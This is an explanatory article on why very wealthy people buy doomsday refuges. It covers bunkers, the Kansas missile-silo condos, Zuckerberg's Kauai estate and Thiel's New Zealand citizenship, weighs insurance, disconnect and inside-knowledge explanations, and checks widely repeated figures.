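# Why wealthy people prepare for societal collapse

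## Private refuges and the explanations offered for them

Some very wealthy people own a place where they expect to live through a catastrophe, such as a steel shelter under the lawn, a flat in an old missile silo or a house on the far side of the world. This is an expensive form of a common practice called prepping, which means storing supplies, learning skills or securing a place to live in case normal services or public order fail. The term also covers a household that keeps a week of tinned food. A private refuge is any place that someone secures for use in a catastrophe. Because this definition depends on purpose, it can be hard to tell a doomsday bunker from a solid basement. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet planned for his Hawaiian estate. When asked whether it was a doomsday bunker, he answered with a flat no, according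 to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* (2025).

The dangers are mostly tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do very great harm, such as nuclear war, a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, or a long failure of the electricity grid. Evan Osnos, a *New Yorker* writer who interviewed wealthy survivalists in technology and finance, found them less interested in the trigger than in the aftermath. He said in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, a radio interview of January 2017, that they feared government and its systems would stop working for a time. People in Silicon Valley call a refuge held against that possibility "apocalypse insurance", a phrase that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made public in 2017. The main dispute is over whether that description is honest or flattering.

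### What people buy

The simplest refuge is a prefabricated shelter that a contractor buries in the garden. Atlas Survival Shelters, a Texas manufacturer, has advertised a small concrete one for $20,000 to customers who order in advance, with a hatch, a ladder and an air filter that can be cranked by hand when the power is out. The firm's prices run to more than $10 million, according to Audacy, an American broadcaster. People with less to spend can join a shared compound. *Bunker Mentality* (2025), from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, describes Fortitude Ranch, a 50-acre compound in West Virginia that costs between $2,000 and $20,000 to join. At the other extreme, the Swiss company Oppidum fits out bunkers on clients' own land for $10 million to $100 million.

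The Survival Condo in Kansas is the converted missile silo that journalists visit. The silo dates from 1961, held a nuclear missile and went out of service in 1965. Larry Hall, a developer and survivalist, bought it in 2008 for $300,000 and spent about $20 million turning it into underground flats. The complex can hold 75 people. It has stores of food and fuel, and Hall told Osnos that it could run indefinitely with hydroponic vegetables, farmed fish and wind turbines. The flats have no windows, so video screens show a live picture of the surface or another view the resident chooses. One prospective buyer wanted the view from her New York apartment.

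A full floor of 1,820 square feet at Survival Condo costs $3 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Enjoy freshly-baked brownies in a luxury underground condo as doomsday rages outside*. The company's price list, *Secure a Custom Bunker Or Luxury Condo Unit Today*, gives $1.5 million for a half floor. Both prices include furniture, special equipment and access to the building's systems. Buyers have to pay cash because banks will not lend on this type of home, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Survival Condo Silo 1, Kansas*.

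A fortified estate is a house for everyday use that can also operate in isolation. One waterfront compound in the Florida Keys, listed at $35 million, has a generator that can run the whole property and a windowless "situation room" with the controls for power, pumps and security. The agent told Curran and Cameron (2026), in *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers*, that the present owners built it mainly to withstand hurricanes. Hurricanes are not a remote risk in the Keys, and a lot of apparent preparation for collapse may be meant for bad weather.

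A house abroad is meant to protect its owner through distance rather than concrete. The owner also needs a legal right to enter and stay, since the country may close its borders in the kind of crisis the house is meant for. Buyers therefore look for residency or citizenship along with the land. The usual example is Peter Thiel, an early investor in PayPal, who became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending 12 days there. Applicants normally have to live in the country for most of five years. Planners later rejected his proposal for an 18-acre lodge set into the hills of the South Island because of its effect on the landscape.

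### From the backyard to the silo

Private refuges did not start with the rich. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy called on Americans to protect their families against nuclear attack, and companies were selling home fallout shelters within weeks. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), by the historian Thomas Bishop, shows that their customers were middle-class homeowners. A Chicago firm advertised shelters from $200, and a federal agency let families refinance their homes for shelters costing up to $10,000. The comparison to insurance also dates from then. "We owe that kind of insurance to our families and to our country," Kennedy said, as quoted by CBS News, and a Florida company asked people who already had life insurance what they had done about "life assurance". Most households declined. They doubted that the shelters would work and distrusted the salesmen, and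 people argued bitterly about what they owed their neighbours. An estimated 600 shelter firms went bankrupt within two years.

The survivalism of the 1970s grew out of the oil shock and inflation. Its bestsellers taught readers to grow food and build their own houses, and its ideal was a rural retreat far from cities. Osnos traces its later growth to Ronald Reagan's message that government was the problem, and then to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which convinced several of his interviewees that the state could not protect them even when it had days of warning.

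Hall's silo belongs to the next phase. When a reporter for WGBH (2012), a Boston public broadcaster, toured it, the first flat was still at the rough plumbing stage and was planned to sell for $2 million. Osnos's *New Yorker* article of January 2017 then drew wide attention to wealthy buyers. The latest wave came in November 2026, when cyberattacks and outages during the war between the United States and Iran set off what sellers call a surge of interest. Vice President JD Vance said friends had asked him whether to build a bunker and he had told them no.

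### Three explanations

According to the insurance argument, a refuge is a reasonable purchase for someone who can easily afford it, even if collapse is unlikely. Ron Hubbard, who runs Atlas Survival Shelters, describes his customers' attitude in Fortune (2024) as "better to have it and not need it". The argument depends heavily on the price being small relative to the buyer's wealth. RTÉ puts Thiel's fortune at about $17 billion, so a $3 million flat would cost him about the same share of his wealth as a $35 purchase would cost a household worth $200,000.

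A refuge is "insurance" only in a slightly loose sense, since no company pays out after the disaster. Economists would call it self-insurance, meaning spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens. They distinguish this from self-protection, which is spending that makes the loss less likely, such as work to prevent a war or a pandemic.

That contrast is close to the complaint behind the disconnect argument, the claim that building a refuge shows, or causes, a loss of concern for other people and for shared institutions. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who dislikes the survivalism around him, told Osnos that he asks people with plans for the apocalypse how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He thinks that if they fear unrest, they could spend money on addressing its causes. If a refuge only shows a loss of concern, its owner was already indifferent before building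 it. But a refuge could also cause that loss by changing incentives, because even a kind person with somewhere to go has less reason to keep up what everyone else depends on.

The inside-knowledge claim is that the rich prepare because they know of dangers that the public does not. People usually pose it as a question, as the BBC and RTÉ both do. Sarah Burris, in *Trump retreats to a literal bunker* (2026), relays a more pointed version from Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, who remarks that technology billionaires are building bunkers while telling everyone that things will be fine. Taylor infers what the billionaires know from what they build, but whether the bunkers are evidence of inside knowledge is the point in dispute. Ilya Sutskever is a better example. In 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, he reportedly told colleagues that they would build a bunker before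 releasing an AI that matched human intelligence, and he did know things about the technology that outsiders did not. However, this was a single remark in a meeting, reported second-hand, and the fear behind it was already public.

A mild form of the claim relies only on public information. The head of a large technology company explained to Osnos that grocery shops depend on a supply chain, the supply chain on satellite positioning, and satellite positioning partly on the internet, which has its own weak points. Engineers may take these dependencies more seriously than other people do, in which case they are buying insurance based on a higher estimate of the risk.

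People who offer these explanations seldom say what would count against them. Some expectations follow from the reasoning all the same.

| | Who prepares | How much they spend | What else they do with their money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance argument | Anyone who sees some risk and can easily pay, so more people as wealth rises | A small share of their wealth, and more when danger seems closer | Much the same as equally rich people without a refuge; some also pay for prevention |
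| Disconnect argument | People who depend least on public services and trust others least | No particular amount, but a good deal of it on keeping others out | Give less to charity and shared institutions than equally rich people without a refuge |
| Inside-knowledge claim | People with access to secret information, rich or not | Large sums, suddenly, against one specific danger | Sell what that danger would ruin and move their families early |

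Rich people can afford refuges more easily and depend less on public services, so both the insurance and disconnect arguments would lead us to expect more refuges among them. Wealth alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Knowing that a bunker cost its owner a trivial fraction of a fortune does not help much either, because an indifferent person might also spend little. The small expense does count against the strong form of the inside knowledge argument, since someone who knew that disaster was coming would be unlikely to spend so little.

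Owners' other spending is better evidence of whether refuges are a sign of indifference. A person who buys a silo flat and also pays for pandemic research seems to be buying the flat as careful insurance, which counts against indifference. If a buyer gives nothing away, that is weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem, because plenty of rich people without refuges give nothing away either. A useful study would have to compare people of similar wealth with and without refuges, and to test the causal version of the disconnect argument, it would have to track the same people before and after they buy.

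Some motives fit none of the three. Hubbard told Audacy that some customers have wanted a bunker since childhood and see others turning theirs into games rooms. Very rich people also have to consider kidnapping and burglary in normal times, as RTÉ points out, and a strong room helps protect against both.

### Why, whether it is rational, and whether it is right

These explanations can all be true. The insurance argument explains why someone would buy a refuge, and the disconnect argument is a criticism of the buyer's character or of the purchase's effects. A refuge can be good value for the buyer and bad for everyone else. Inside knowledge, if anyone had it, would only raise the probability of collapse used in the insurance calculation.

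Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why people prepare, whether preparing is rational, and whether it is morally right. People may prepare out of fear, out of habit or because a salesman persuaded them. Whether preparing is rational depends on the price, the chance of disaster and whether the refuge would work, not on the buyer's state of mind, so a refuge bought in a panic can still be good value. Whether it is right depends on what the buyer owes to other people.

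Levchin's question about the homeless shelter raises a moral objection. It may well embarrass a bunker's owner, but it does not show that the bunker is a waste of money, and an owner who replies that the bunker was cheap has not answered Levchin. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and tried survivalism himself in the 1970s, disagrees with the preppers about the probability of collapse, an objection that does not depend on concern for others. He told Osnos that he had come to be more impressed by how well societies recover, and that ordinary life will more likely go on, with its ordinary problems.

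### Why direct evidence is scarce

Very few people own luxury refuges. The Survival Condo has 12 flats, and a market report cited by Fortune valued the whole American market for bomb and fallout shelters at $137 million in 2023, about half the cost RTÉ gives for Zuckerberg's Hawaiian compound. An opinion poll of a thousand adults would probably not include even one owner of a luxury refuge.

Those who do own a refuge have good reason to keep quiet about it, since it is worth less once strangers know where it is. Carpenters and electricians on Zuckerberg's estate had to sign agreements not to discuss their work, the BBC notes, citing *Wired*, and a six-foot wall hid the site from a nearby road. Osnos came across the subject by chance when a technology executive sitting next to him on an aeroplane brought it up and warned him that he would not find much about it in public.

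Sellers, by contrast, talk freely. Hall has a website and gives tours, and most information about wealthy buyers comes from people who hope to sell them something. These people can mainly report enquiries. While Hall's silo was being converted, Michigan Public (2012) reported a remark that there had been lots of emails and phone calls but that "the actual purchase is more difficult". Reports of the November 2026 surge also rely on estate agents and builders. Curran and Cameron quote several of them on rising interest but give no count of completed sales.

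Rumour sometimes takes the place of evidence. In October 2026, The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) debunked a widely shared story that Ukraine's president had spent millions of Western taxpayers' money on a personal bunker in Nova Scotia. Even the most familiar statistic in the field, that about half of the super-wealthy have some form of apocalypse insurance, is an estimate by one man, Reid Hoffman.

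## What wealthy preppers and their suppliers say

Most of the wealthy preppers often named in news coverage first explained themselves to *The New Yorker*. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, did so in 2016, and several others spoke to Evan Osnos for an article published in January 2017. Osnos interviewed people in technology and finance who knew about the subject and were willing to discuss it, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many rich people prepare privately or have never considered it.

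Several of the people whom headlines called billionaires were rich but not billionaires. Steve Huffman was the chief executive and co-founder of Reddit, and the whole company was worth about $600 million, according to Fresh Air. Antonio García Martínez had been a product manager at Facebook, and Tim Chang was a managing director at a venture-capital firm. Few of them described having a bunker. Huffman had food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for getting out of town. The head of an investment firm, whom Fox News' *Tech billionaires reportedly stock up on 'apocalypse insurance'* (2017) does not name, did claim to have an underground bunker with an air filter, and he also kept a helicopter fuelled.

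### Unrest and resentment

Osnos's interviewees worried most about a gradual loss of social stability. They saw inequality as a source of tension and thought they might one day feel unsafe in their own homes and would then leave for a compound or another country. A distant house is much more useful in a slow collapse than in a sudden one, because the owner has time to reach it. Max Levchin, a PayPal co-founder who dislikes prepping, told Osnos that the people around him were afraid of "the pitchforks", meaning a larger and angrier version of the Occupy protests.

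Interviewees mentioned AI mainly as a cause of unemployment. Many expected it to take a growing share of jobs and the public to blame Silicon Valley, according to a passage by Osnos reproduced in The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017). Reid Hoffman said he had heard this from "a bunch of people" and asked whether the country was going to turn against the wealthy.

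These are awkward things for rich people to admit, which is some reason to believe them. Someone who wanted a respectable reason for owning a refuge would do better to mention earthquakes than to say that the public may attack him, perhaps because of something his own industry made.

García Martínez bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 presidential campaign, and brought in generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition. He told Osnos that a society can fall into chaos when it loses its founding myth, which Osnos took to mean the shared belief that American politics and institutions work and are worth taking part in. García Martínez was dismissive of people who imagine surviving alone. He thought anyone who wanted to last would have to "form a local militia", and he chose a place far from cities but not too far from other people.

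Huffman feared that government would stop working for a while. He had eye surgery so that he would not need glasses or contact lenses if shops ran out of them. Others feared dictatorship. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, told Osnos that a friend at a hedge fund had called him after Donald Trump's election. The friend reasoned that a home overseas would have a very high expected value if Trump turned out to be a fascist dictator. A silo in Kansas would be little use against that danger because Kansas would still be under his government. Osnos was surprised to find preppers on both the left and the right, and the difference between fearing collapse and fearing dictatorship may partly explain why some bought ammunition and others looked for homes abroad.

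### Disease, earthquakes, war and AI

Osnos described some of the other dangers as the stuff of ordinary disaster movies, such as an Ebola outbreak that spread much further than the real one, or an earthquake on the San Andreas fault. People in San Francisco have good reason to store water for an earthquake, so having such supplies is not evidence that they expect society to collapse.

Altman's 2016 list is the best-known inventory. He said he had guns, gold, medicines including antibiotics and potassium iodide, water, batteries, gas masks from the Israeli army, and land at Big Sur on the California coast that he could fly to. He also said he tried not to think about it too much. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents the stockpile as preparation for a catastrophe caused by AI. Skinner (2025), a commentator who also quotes the list, names three threats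 behind it: a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war.

The longer list of threats fits Altman's supplies better than AI alone does. None of the supplies he named is specific to AI, and one of them, potassium iodide, protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. Harrison Dupré's 2025 account, written when AI was the prevailing fear, gives him a narrower motive than he seems to have had. Altman also told *The New Yorker* that he planned to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand if a pandemic struck.

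Ilya Sutskever's proposal for a bunker concerned only AI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he suggested an underground shelter for OpenAI's top scientists and said, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The BBC points out that it is unclear who he meant by "we". If he meant the staff, the shelter would have been closer to a safety measure for people in a dangerous job than to a rich man's private refuge.

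People with much less money have acted on the same fear. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry, who saw about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. Henry was making a shelter against a pathogen that an AI might create or help to create. He planned to use a positive-pressure tent, of the kind sold for growing plants, with several high-grade air filters stacked in front of the intake and three years' food inside. He thought it would probably cost less than $10,000, and later turned to building something more permanent on land in California. The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn sells a ready-made version for $39,000 and has taken advance orders. A Chinese translation of Price's report appears in Budongjing's *They Have Stopped Paying Social Security and Plan to Spend All Their Savings*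 (2026).

Henry, who is not one of the very rich, was building a shelter against a catastrophe while also trying to prevent it. He said he worked at a small laboratory that was trying to make AI safe and gave a third of his income to non-profit organisations with the same aim.

### Hedges, holiday homes and habits

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, stated the insurance argument clearly to Osnos. He wrote in an email that preppers consider collapse remote but think it has "a very severe downside", so it is logical for them to spend a fraction of their net worth to hedge against it. Wong referred to preppers as "they", although he had had eye surgery for the same reason as Huffman. Kan's friend talked about expected value, and Osnos said that others described their preparations as hedging. Professional investors tend to talk about most things this way, so their language doesn't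 show that any of them had calculated the odds of collapse.

Chang's preparations would make sense even if nothing ever went wrong. In a passage that Longreads quotes, he said he was buying property partly for the income and partly "to have havens to go to". He and his wife also kept bags packed for themselves and their four-year-old daughter. If rent covers a house's costs, keeping it as a refuge costs the owner almost nothing extra, so not all of the purchase price is money spent out of fear.

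Chang also described how the habit spreads. He and others in Silicon Valley met for what he called "financial-hacking dinners", where they compared backup plans such as cryptocurrency, second passports and holiday homes abroad. The investor with the helicopter said that many of his friends had guns, motorcycles and gold coins, and that this was no longer very rare. Two heads of the same company had eye surgery to prepare for a disaster. In such a small circle, people may prepare mainly because their friends do, and later give whichever danger they discussed at dinner as the reason.

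None of these people said they had prepared for status or for fun, but hardly anyone would tell a reporter that they had bought a bunker to impress their friends, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence. Outsiders have suggested these motives, and a Quartz article described a doomsday plan as "one more toy to buy once you've bought everything else". That could well be true of some of them. Marvin Liao, a partner at a venture-capital firm, bought weapons and took archery classes, and plenty of people learn archery because they enjoy it.

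Mark Zuckerberg's denial is also hard to use as evidence. Asked about a doomsday bunker, he said no and described the space under his Hawaiian estate as "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement". He would say this if it were an ordinary basement, but also if it were a bunker and he did not want strangers turning up at it. His answer shows how he wants people to see the place, so evidence about what he is building has to come from elsewhere.

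### The guess about half of all billionaires

Hoffman told Osnos that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of apocalypse insurance. News reports in January 2017 mostly left out how he qualified this much-quoted estimate. Stacy (2026), in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, a personal newsletter hostile to the people it covers, includes more of what he said. Hoffman compared the choice to buying a vacation home, and said such a place serves as a "safety blanket for this thing that scares me". Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* also includes the "safety blanket" remark.

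Later writers broadened the claim in different ways. Business Insider explained apocalypse insurance with the words "like an underground bunker", which suggests something much more extreme than a vacation home. Grazia's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Are Buying Bunkers To Prepare For The Apocalypse* applied the figure to more than half of "those at Silicon Valley", which would include ordinary employees. By 2025, the BBC was presenting Hoffman's estimate as half of the super-wealthy in general.

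The figure was still circulating in December 2026, when the German newspaper *Bild* ran an article on Silicon Valley's bunkers. Petrov (2026) summarised the article for the Russian news service Vesti in *Silicon Valley Billionaires Are Building Bunkers in Case of Apocalypse*, writing that "by some estimates" every second Silicon Valley billionaire has already acquired a secluded plot or a fortified site. The figure was originally one man's guess, but Petrov doesn't say so or give its date.

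Nobody who made or repeated this guess counted anything. The original guess is also hard to interpret because of its comparison with vacation homes. Most billionaires probably own several houses, and at least one is likely to be somewhere quiet. That house counts as a refuge if the owner has ever thought of going there in a crisis, as a great many people with country houses have. On this reading, Hoffman could be right that more than half of his peers have apocalypse insurance, even if very few of them have built anything underground.

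Hoffman was well placed to hear about these plans because he was a billionaire who knew other billionaires. He told Osnos that saying you were buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink, say no more", and that the next step might be an introduction to a broker who sold old missile silos. But his estimate of how common the practice is is probably too high, because people who prepare are more likely to bring up the subject with friends than people who don't.

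### Five men in the desert

The other famous testimony comes from Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who calls himself a Marxist and writes about the harm that technology companies do. He first described the episode in a 2018 online article and gives a longer account in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022).

Douglas Rushkoff was invited to address some "ultra-wealthy stakeholders" in the desert for a good fee. He expected to speak on a stage, but his audience came in and sat down around a table with him. They were five men from the upper levels of technology investing and hedge funds, and at least two were billionaires.

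They did not want the speech he had prepared. They asked whether bitcoin or ethereum was the better investment, whether virtual or augmented reality would win, and whether China or Google would get quantum computing first. Then they asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. The rest of their questions were about survival, such as whether global warming or biological warfare was the greater threat, how long to plan to live without outside help, whether a shelter needed its own air supply, and how likely the groundwater was to be contaminated.

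The chief executive of a brokerage house said his underground bunkers were almost finished and asked how to keep "authority over my security force after the event". The men used "the event" to mean whatever caused society to break down, which might be environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, a virus or a computer attack. Like Osnos's interviewees, they had thought more about the aftermath than the cause.

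The group spent the rest of the hour on the question about guards. One of the men had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound at his signal, but it was not clear how he would pay them once money was worthless. The group discussed locking up the food with combinations that only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots. When Rushkoff advised them to start treating their guards as friends now, the men rolled their eyes.

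Rushkoff wondered afterwards whether the men had been playing a game, each betting that his own escape plan was the best. He decided they had not, because people who only wanted to test their plans would have hired a security expert, and because these men kept using words like "sovereignty" and "autonomy". From this he developed a theory about wealthy people's wish to escape from everyone else. The meeting is better evidence for the narrower claim that at least one rich man was building a bunker and worried most about the people he would share it with.

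Even that depends on Rushkoff alone. He does not name the men or the place, so nobody can check his account with the others who were there. He also based a book on the story. This is no reason to think he made it up, and the fears he describes are close to those Osnos had reported a year before Rushkoff's first article. But the details about the collars and combination locks come from his memory, and he strongly disapproved of the men. He also could not have known how serious they were.

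The story has grown in the retelling, starting with Rushkoff's own account. He says that at least two of the five men were billionaires, but a few paragraphs later he describes what "the billionaires" considered. A review of his book in The Conversation calls all five hedge-fund billionaires and describes the nearly finished bunker as newly completed. The Nation (2024) says the men asked whether New Zealand or Alaska was the best place for a doomsday shelter, whereas in Rushkoff's account they asked where climate change would do less damage. By November 2026, *They call it "The Event"* (Mark, 2026) was telling readers of an investment blog that "the billionaires" already have a name for what is coming, attributing to billionaires in general a phrase that five men had used in one room.

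The Conversation's reviewer complains that Rushkoff did not interview any of the technology billionaires he writes about. The reviewer found him dismissive of them rather than curious, and too quick to treat their bunkers as metaphors.

### Sellers and their visitors

After Rushkoff's first article appeared, an estate agent with disaster-proof listings, a company taking reservations for its third underground project, and a security firm were among the businesses that asked him for an introduction to the five men. These businesses would have had less need to pursue five wealthy preppers through a media theorist if half of all billionaires were already customers.

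The supplier who interested Rushkoff most was JC Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia who had seen the Soviet system collapse. Cole was setting up farms within three hours of New York where investors could live through a crisis, protected by fences, cameras and armed guards. He kept one location secret. He also wanted to train young farmers and spread locally owned farms around the country, because he thought people with food would be less likely to storm the gates. For $3 million, an investor would get both self-insurance, through a place in the compound, and self-protection, through a share in a business that might make a catastrophe less likely.

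Cole, who sells armed retreats, told Rushkoff that he was less worried about gangs with guns than about a woman at the end of the drive, holding a baby and asking for food. He did not want to have to decide whether to feed her.

Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about him. Rushkoff explains this by saying that wealthy preppers would rather prepare alone than cooperate with a community of farmers. That may be right, but one failed pitch is weak evidence. Even a public-spirited buyer might have balked at paying $3 million for a stake in an untested farming business.

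Mark O'Connell travelled more widely for *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020), and described the trips in an interview published by Michigan Public as *Author's 'End Of The World' Tour Goes Inside Prairie Bunkers* (2020). In South Dakota he visited a former munitions site with more than 500 concrete and steel bunkers under mounds of grass. The developer, Robert Vicino, quoted him about $35,000 for an empty one, which the buyer would then fit out. The site was meant to shelter buyers from nuclear war, pandemics and civil unrest, and a private army would patrol its perimeter to keep everyone else out.

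The doomsday preppers in the first part of O'Connell's book were overwhelmingly male and white, and often conservative Christians. He found that they distrusted the state, admired rugged self-reliance and often fantasized about defending their families by force. Osnos, by contrast, found that wealthy preppers came from both left and right. The two writers were probably looking at different groups. Many people who will never own a helicopter can afford a $35,000 bunker, so O'Connell's description may not apply to billionaires.

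O'Connell also went to New Zealand to see Thiel's property. He thought the attraction was fairly obvious, since the country is beautiful, politically stable, rich in fresh water and far from everywhere else. He said you could treat it as an apocalypse retreat or a nice holiday, and that he would probably buy a place there himself if he had the money. Many New Zealanders, particularly Māori, are more suspicious and see rich foreigners buying land as a return of the colonial mindset. O'Connell's explanation of the appeal is his own rather than a buyer's, but it fits what Hoffman said about vacation homes.

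He did not want to join a guarded community. He thinks people who prepare in this way have already decided that civilisation is over. But when COVID-19 began to spread, he took a couple of the survival guides he had bought for research off the shelf and looked through the index in earnest. The Conversation's reviewer recommends O'Connell's book and Bradley Garrett's *Bunker* (2020) for more detail than Rushkoff gives on bunkers and the ideas behind them.

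Sellers can be good witnesses about what a shelter costs, what goes into it and what danger the buyer has in mind. Customers have reason to be honest with them about the danger, because a shelter against fallout needs different equipment from one against burglars. Sellers are much less reliable about demand, because they benefit if people believe that rich and sensible buyers have already signed up. Larry Hall told Osnos that he had sold every flat in his Kansas silo except the one he was keeping, and Osnos was careful to attribute the claim to him. Cole's admission that he had no investors is easier to believe, because it didn't help his business.

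Suppliers' descriptions of their customers also need some care. Rising S, a Texas company that started out making storm shelters for families, sells shelters ranging from an 8-by-12-foot emergency hideout for $40,000 to a model with a pool and a bowling lane for $8.3 million. The price list shows what the company would like to sell, but not whether anyone has bought the most expensive model. Rushkoff guessed from the three crucifixes in the company's logo that it served evangelical Christians more than technology billionaires, which is thin evidence, though he may be right. He describes the clients of Vivos, Vicino's company, as billionaires and then corrects this to "aspiring billionaires".

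### Stated reasons and real ones

In interviews, wealthy people have given very different reasons for preparing, including fear of the poor, fear of a dictator, a wish to hedge and a liking for property that pays rent. No single motive explains them all, and how common each one is remains unknown. Unrest comes up more often than nuclear war in Osnos's reporting, but he interviewed people in the months around a bitter election, and some of them said the election had prompted them. Sutskever, who feared AI, spoke in 2023, when his company was racing to build more powerful AI. People may have been responding sensibly to real changes in the risk, or they may have attached a general unease to whatever was in the news.

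People may also not know their own motives. Someone who prepares because his friends do may believe his motive is worry about the power grid, and asking him again would not reveal the real one.

Comparing the stated fear with what the person bought is more useful, because some purchases have only one likely purpose. Almost nobody would fill a sealed tent with air filters and three years of food unless he was afraid of something in the air, so Henry's account of his motive is easy to believe. The same goes for Altman's potassium iodide, which has little everyday use for a healthy person. Huffman's eye surgery is harder to judge, because millions of people have had it just to stop wearing glasses. Chang's rental properties don't help confirm his motive, because he could have bought the same ones without fearing collapse.

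## What purchases, permits and visas show

Some of what wealthy preppers buy appears in official records. Planning departments hold drawings, immigration agencies count applications, and lawsuits make prices and contracts public. Owners have less control over these records than over what they say in an interview. The records provide good evidence of sizes, dates and costs but weak evidence of motives, because people applying for a basement permit don't have to say what disaster, if any, they are preparing for.

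### Zuckerberg's shelter and basements

The best-documented private estate is Mark Zuckerberg's on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, mainly because *Wired* obtained building plans and spoke to workers. Fortune (2024) summarised the findings. The plans covered more than a dozen buildings with at least 30 bedrooms, including two mansions totalling 57,000 square feet. A tunnel leads to an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. The estate has its own energy and food supplies, and *Wired* put the total cost at more than $270 million. Most accounts give its area as 1,400 acres, but *Mark Zuckerberg is joining Jeff Bezos in Miami's billionaire bunker* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he added about 1,000 more in 2025 and values the property at $300 million.

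The shelter has less than a tenth of the mansions' floor area. A full-floor flat in the Kansas silo costs about $1,650 a square foot, and at that rate the shelter would cost a little over $8 million. Its actual cost isn't public, but most of the $270 million clearly pays for things a rich family would want even if life carried on as normal. A strong underground room is also useful as a storm shelter on Kauai, which a hurricane devastated in 1992.

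Zuckerberg's other underground space, in Palo Alto, California, is larger. He has spent about $110 million on 11 properties there and apparently added 7,000 square feet beneath them. The BBC notes that his building permits refer to basements, while some neighbours call the space a bunker. Reisinger (2016), in *Is Mark Zuckerberg Building a Panic House Near His Home?*, had already interpreted papers filed with the city's planners as a plan for something better than a panic room. But people in expensive suburbs often build underground because they can't build any higher or wider. Palo Alto would also be a strange place to hide if the public turned against Silicon Valley.

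His latest reported purchase is hard to reconcile with the claim that he has inside knowledge. In early 2026 he was reportedly buying a waterfront mansion on Indian Creek, a man-made island near Miami where similar houses sell for $150 million to $200 million. People call the island the "billionaire bunker" because it has its own police force and a single gated bridge. These protect well against burglars and photographers, but someone who secretly knew that society was about to collapse would be unlikely to spend that much on a waterfront house in Florida.

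Tax is a more ordinary possible reason for the move. Campaigners in California were proposing a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, or $10 billion on a fortune of $200 billion. The tax would apply from 1 January 2026, so a move that spring might have come too late to avoid it.

### The claim that the rich spend a fifth of their assets

Douglas Rushkoff, the media theorist who met the five men in the desert, told KCRW, a Los Angeles radio station, that the super-rich are putting roughly 20% of their assets into a "Plan B". The station gives no source for the figure. One way to check it is to compare Zuckerberg's spending with his fortune. Estimates published in 2025 vary with Meta's share price, but $200 billion is a reasonable round number. The last column of the table scales each cost down to a household worth $200,000.

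| | Cost | Share of $200 billion | Same share of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauai shelter alone, at silo-flat prices | about $8 million | 0.004% | $8 |
| Whole Kauai estate | $270 million | 0.14% | $270 |
| Homes in Kauai, Palo Alto, Lake Tahoe, Washington and Miami | up to about $690 million | 0.35% | $690 |
| Rushkoff's 20% | $40 billion | 20% | $40,000 |

Zuckerberg would have to build about 150 estates like the one on Kauai to reach 20% of his fortune. If his fortune were half as large, he would still need about 75.

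The claim also fits poorly with the size of the shelter market. RTÉ put Peter Thiel's fortune at about $17 billion. A fifth of that would be $3.4 billion, about 25 times the size of the whole American market for bomb and fallout shelters in 2023, which a market report valued at $137 million.

Rushkoff's Plan B includes remote islands and leaving the planet as well as bunkers. Elon Musk's holding in SpaceX could take him well past 20% if every share in a rocket company counts as an escape plan. But SpaceX also earns money by launching satellites and selling internet access, and many people own its shares without expecting to leave Earth. For shelters and remote houses, the 20% claim is far too high in the one case where the costs are reasonably well known. A less wealthy prepper could easily spend a much larger share. A $3 million silo flat, for example, would take 15% of a $20 million fortune.

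### Thiel's citizenship

New Zealand granted Thiel citizenship in June 2011, after he had spent 12 days in the country. The public learned of it only in January 2017, and some reports, including one in the Taipei Times, wrongly date the grant to 2017.

The mistake matters because the date rules out some motives. Citizenship granted in 2017 would look like part of the rush of interest in New Zealand that followed Donald Trump's first election, but Thiel's was granted in 2011, before Trump was a candidate and before reporters knew the phrase "apocalypse insurance". Thiel may still have wanted a refuge, as Sam Altman's later remark about flying to New Zealand in a pandemic suggests, but he wasn't reacting to the events that Osnos's interviewees talked about.

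Citizenship gave him a secure right to enter the country, but he still needed permission to build. In 2022, more than a decade after he became a citizen, the local council refused consent for his South Island lodge. The application also made the lodge's design and location public, a serious drawback if the lodge was meant to be a hiding place.

Politicians can also change the terms on which other foreigners invest or buy homes. After the controversy over Thiel, Jacinda Ardern's government in New Zealand tightened investment visa rules, and in 2018 it banned most foreigners from buying homes. A later government relaxed both policies for rich investors.

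### New Zealand's investor visa

New Zealand's Active Investor Plus visa gives residency to people who invest in the country. Immigration New Zealand received 115 applications between September 2022 and March 2025, according to its *2025 changes to the Active Investor Plus Visa and statistics post-change*. New rules took effect on 1 April 2025, and the agency received 637 applications in the following 12 months, according to its *Active Investor Plus improvements provide greater certainty for investors* (2026). By 25 September 2026, it had received 949 applications under the new rules, covering 3,092 people, and had approved 496 of the applications.

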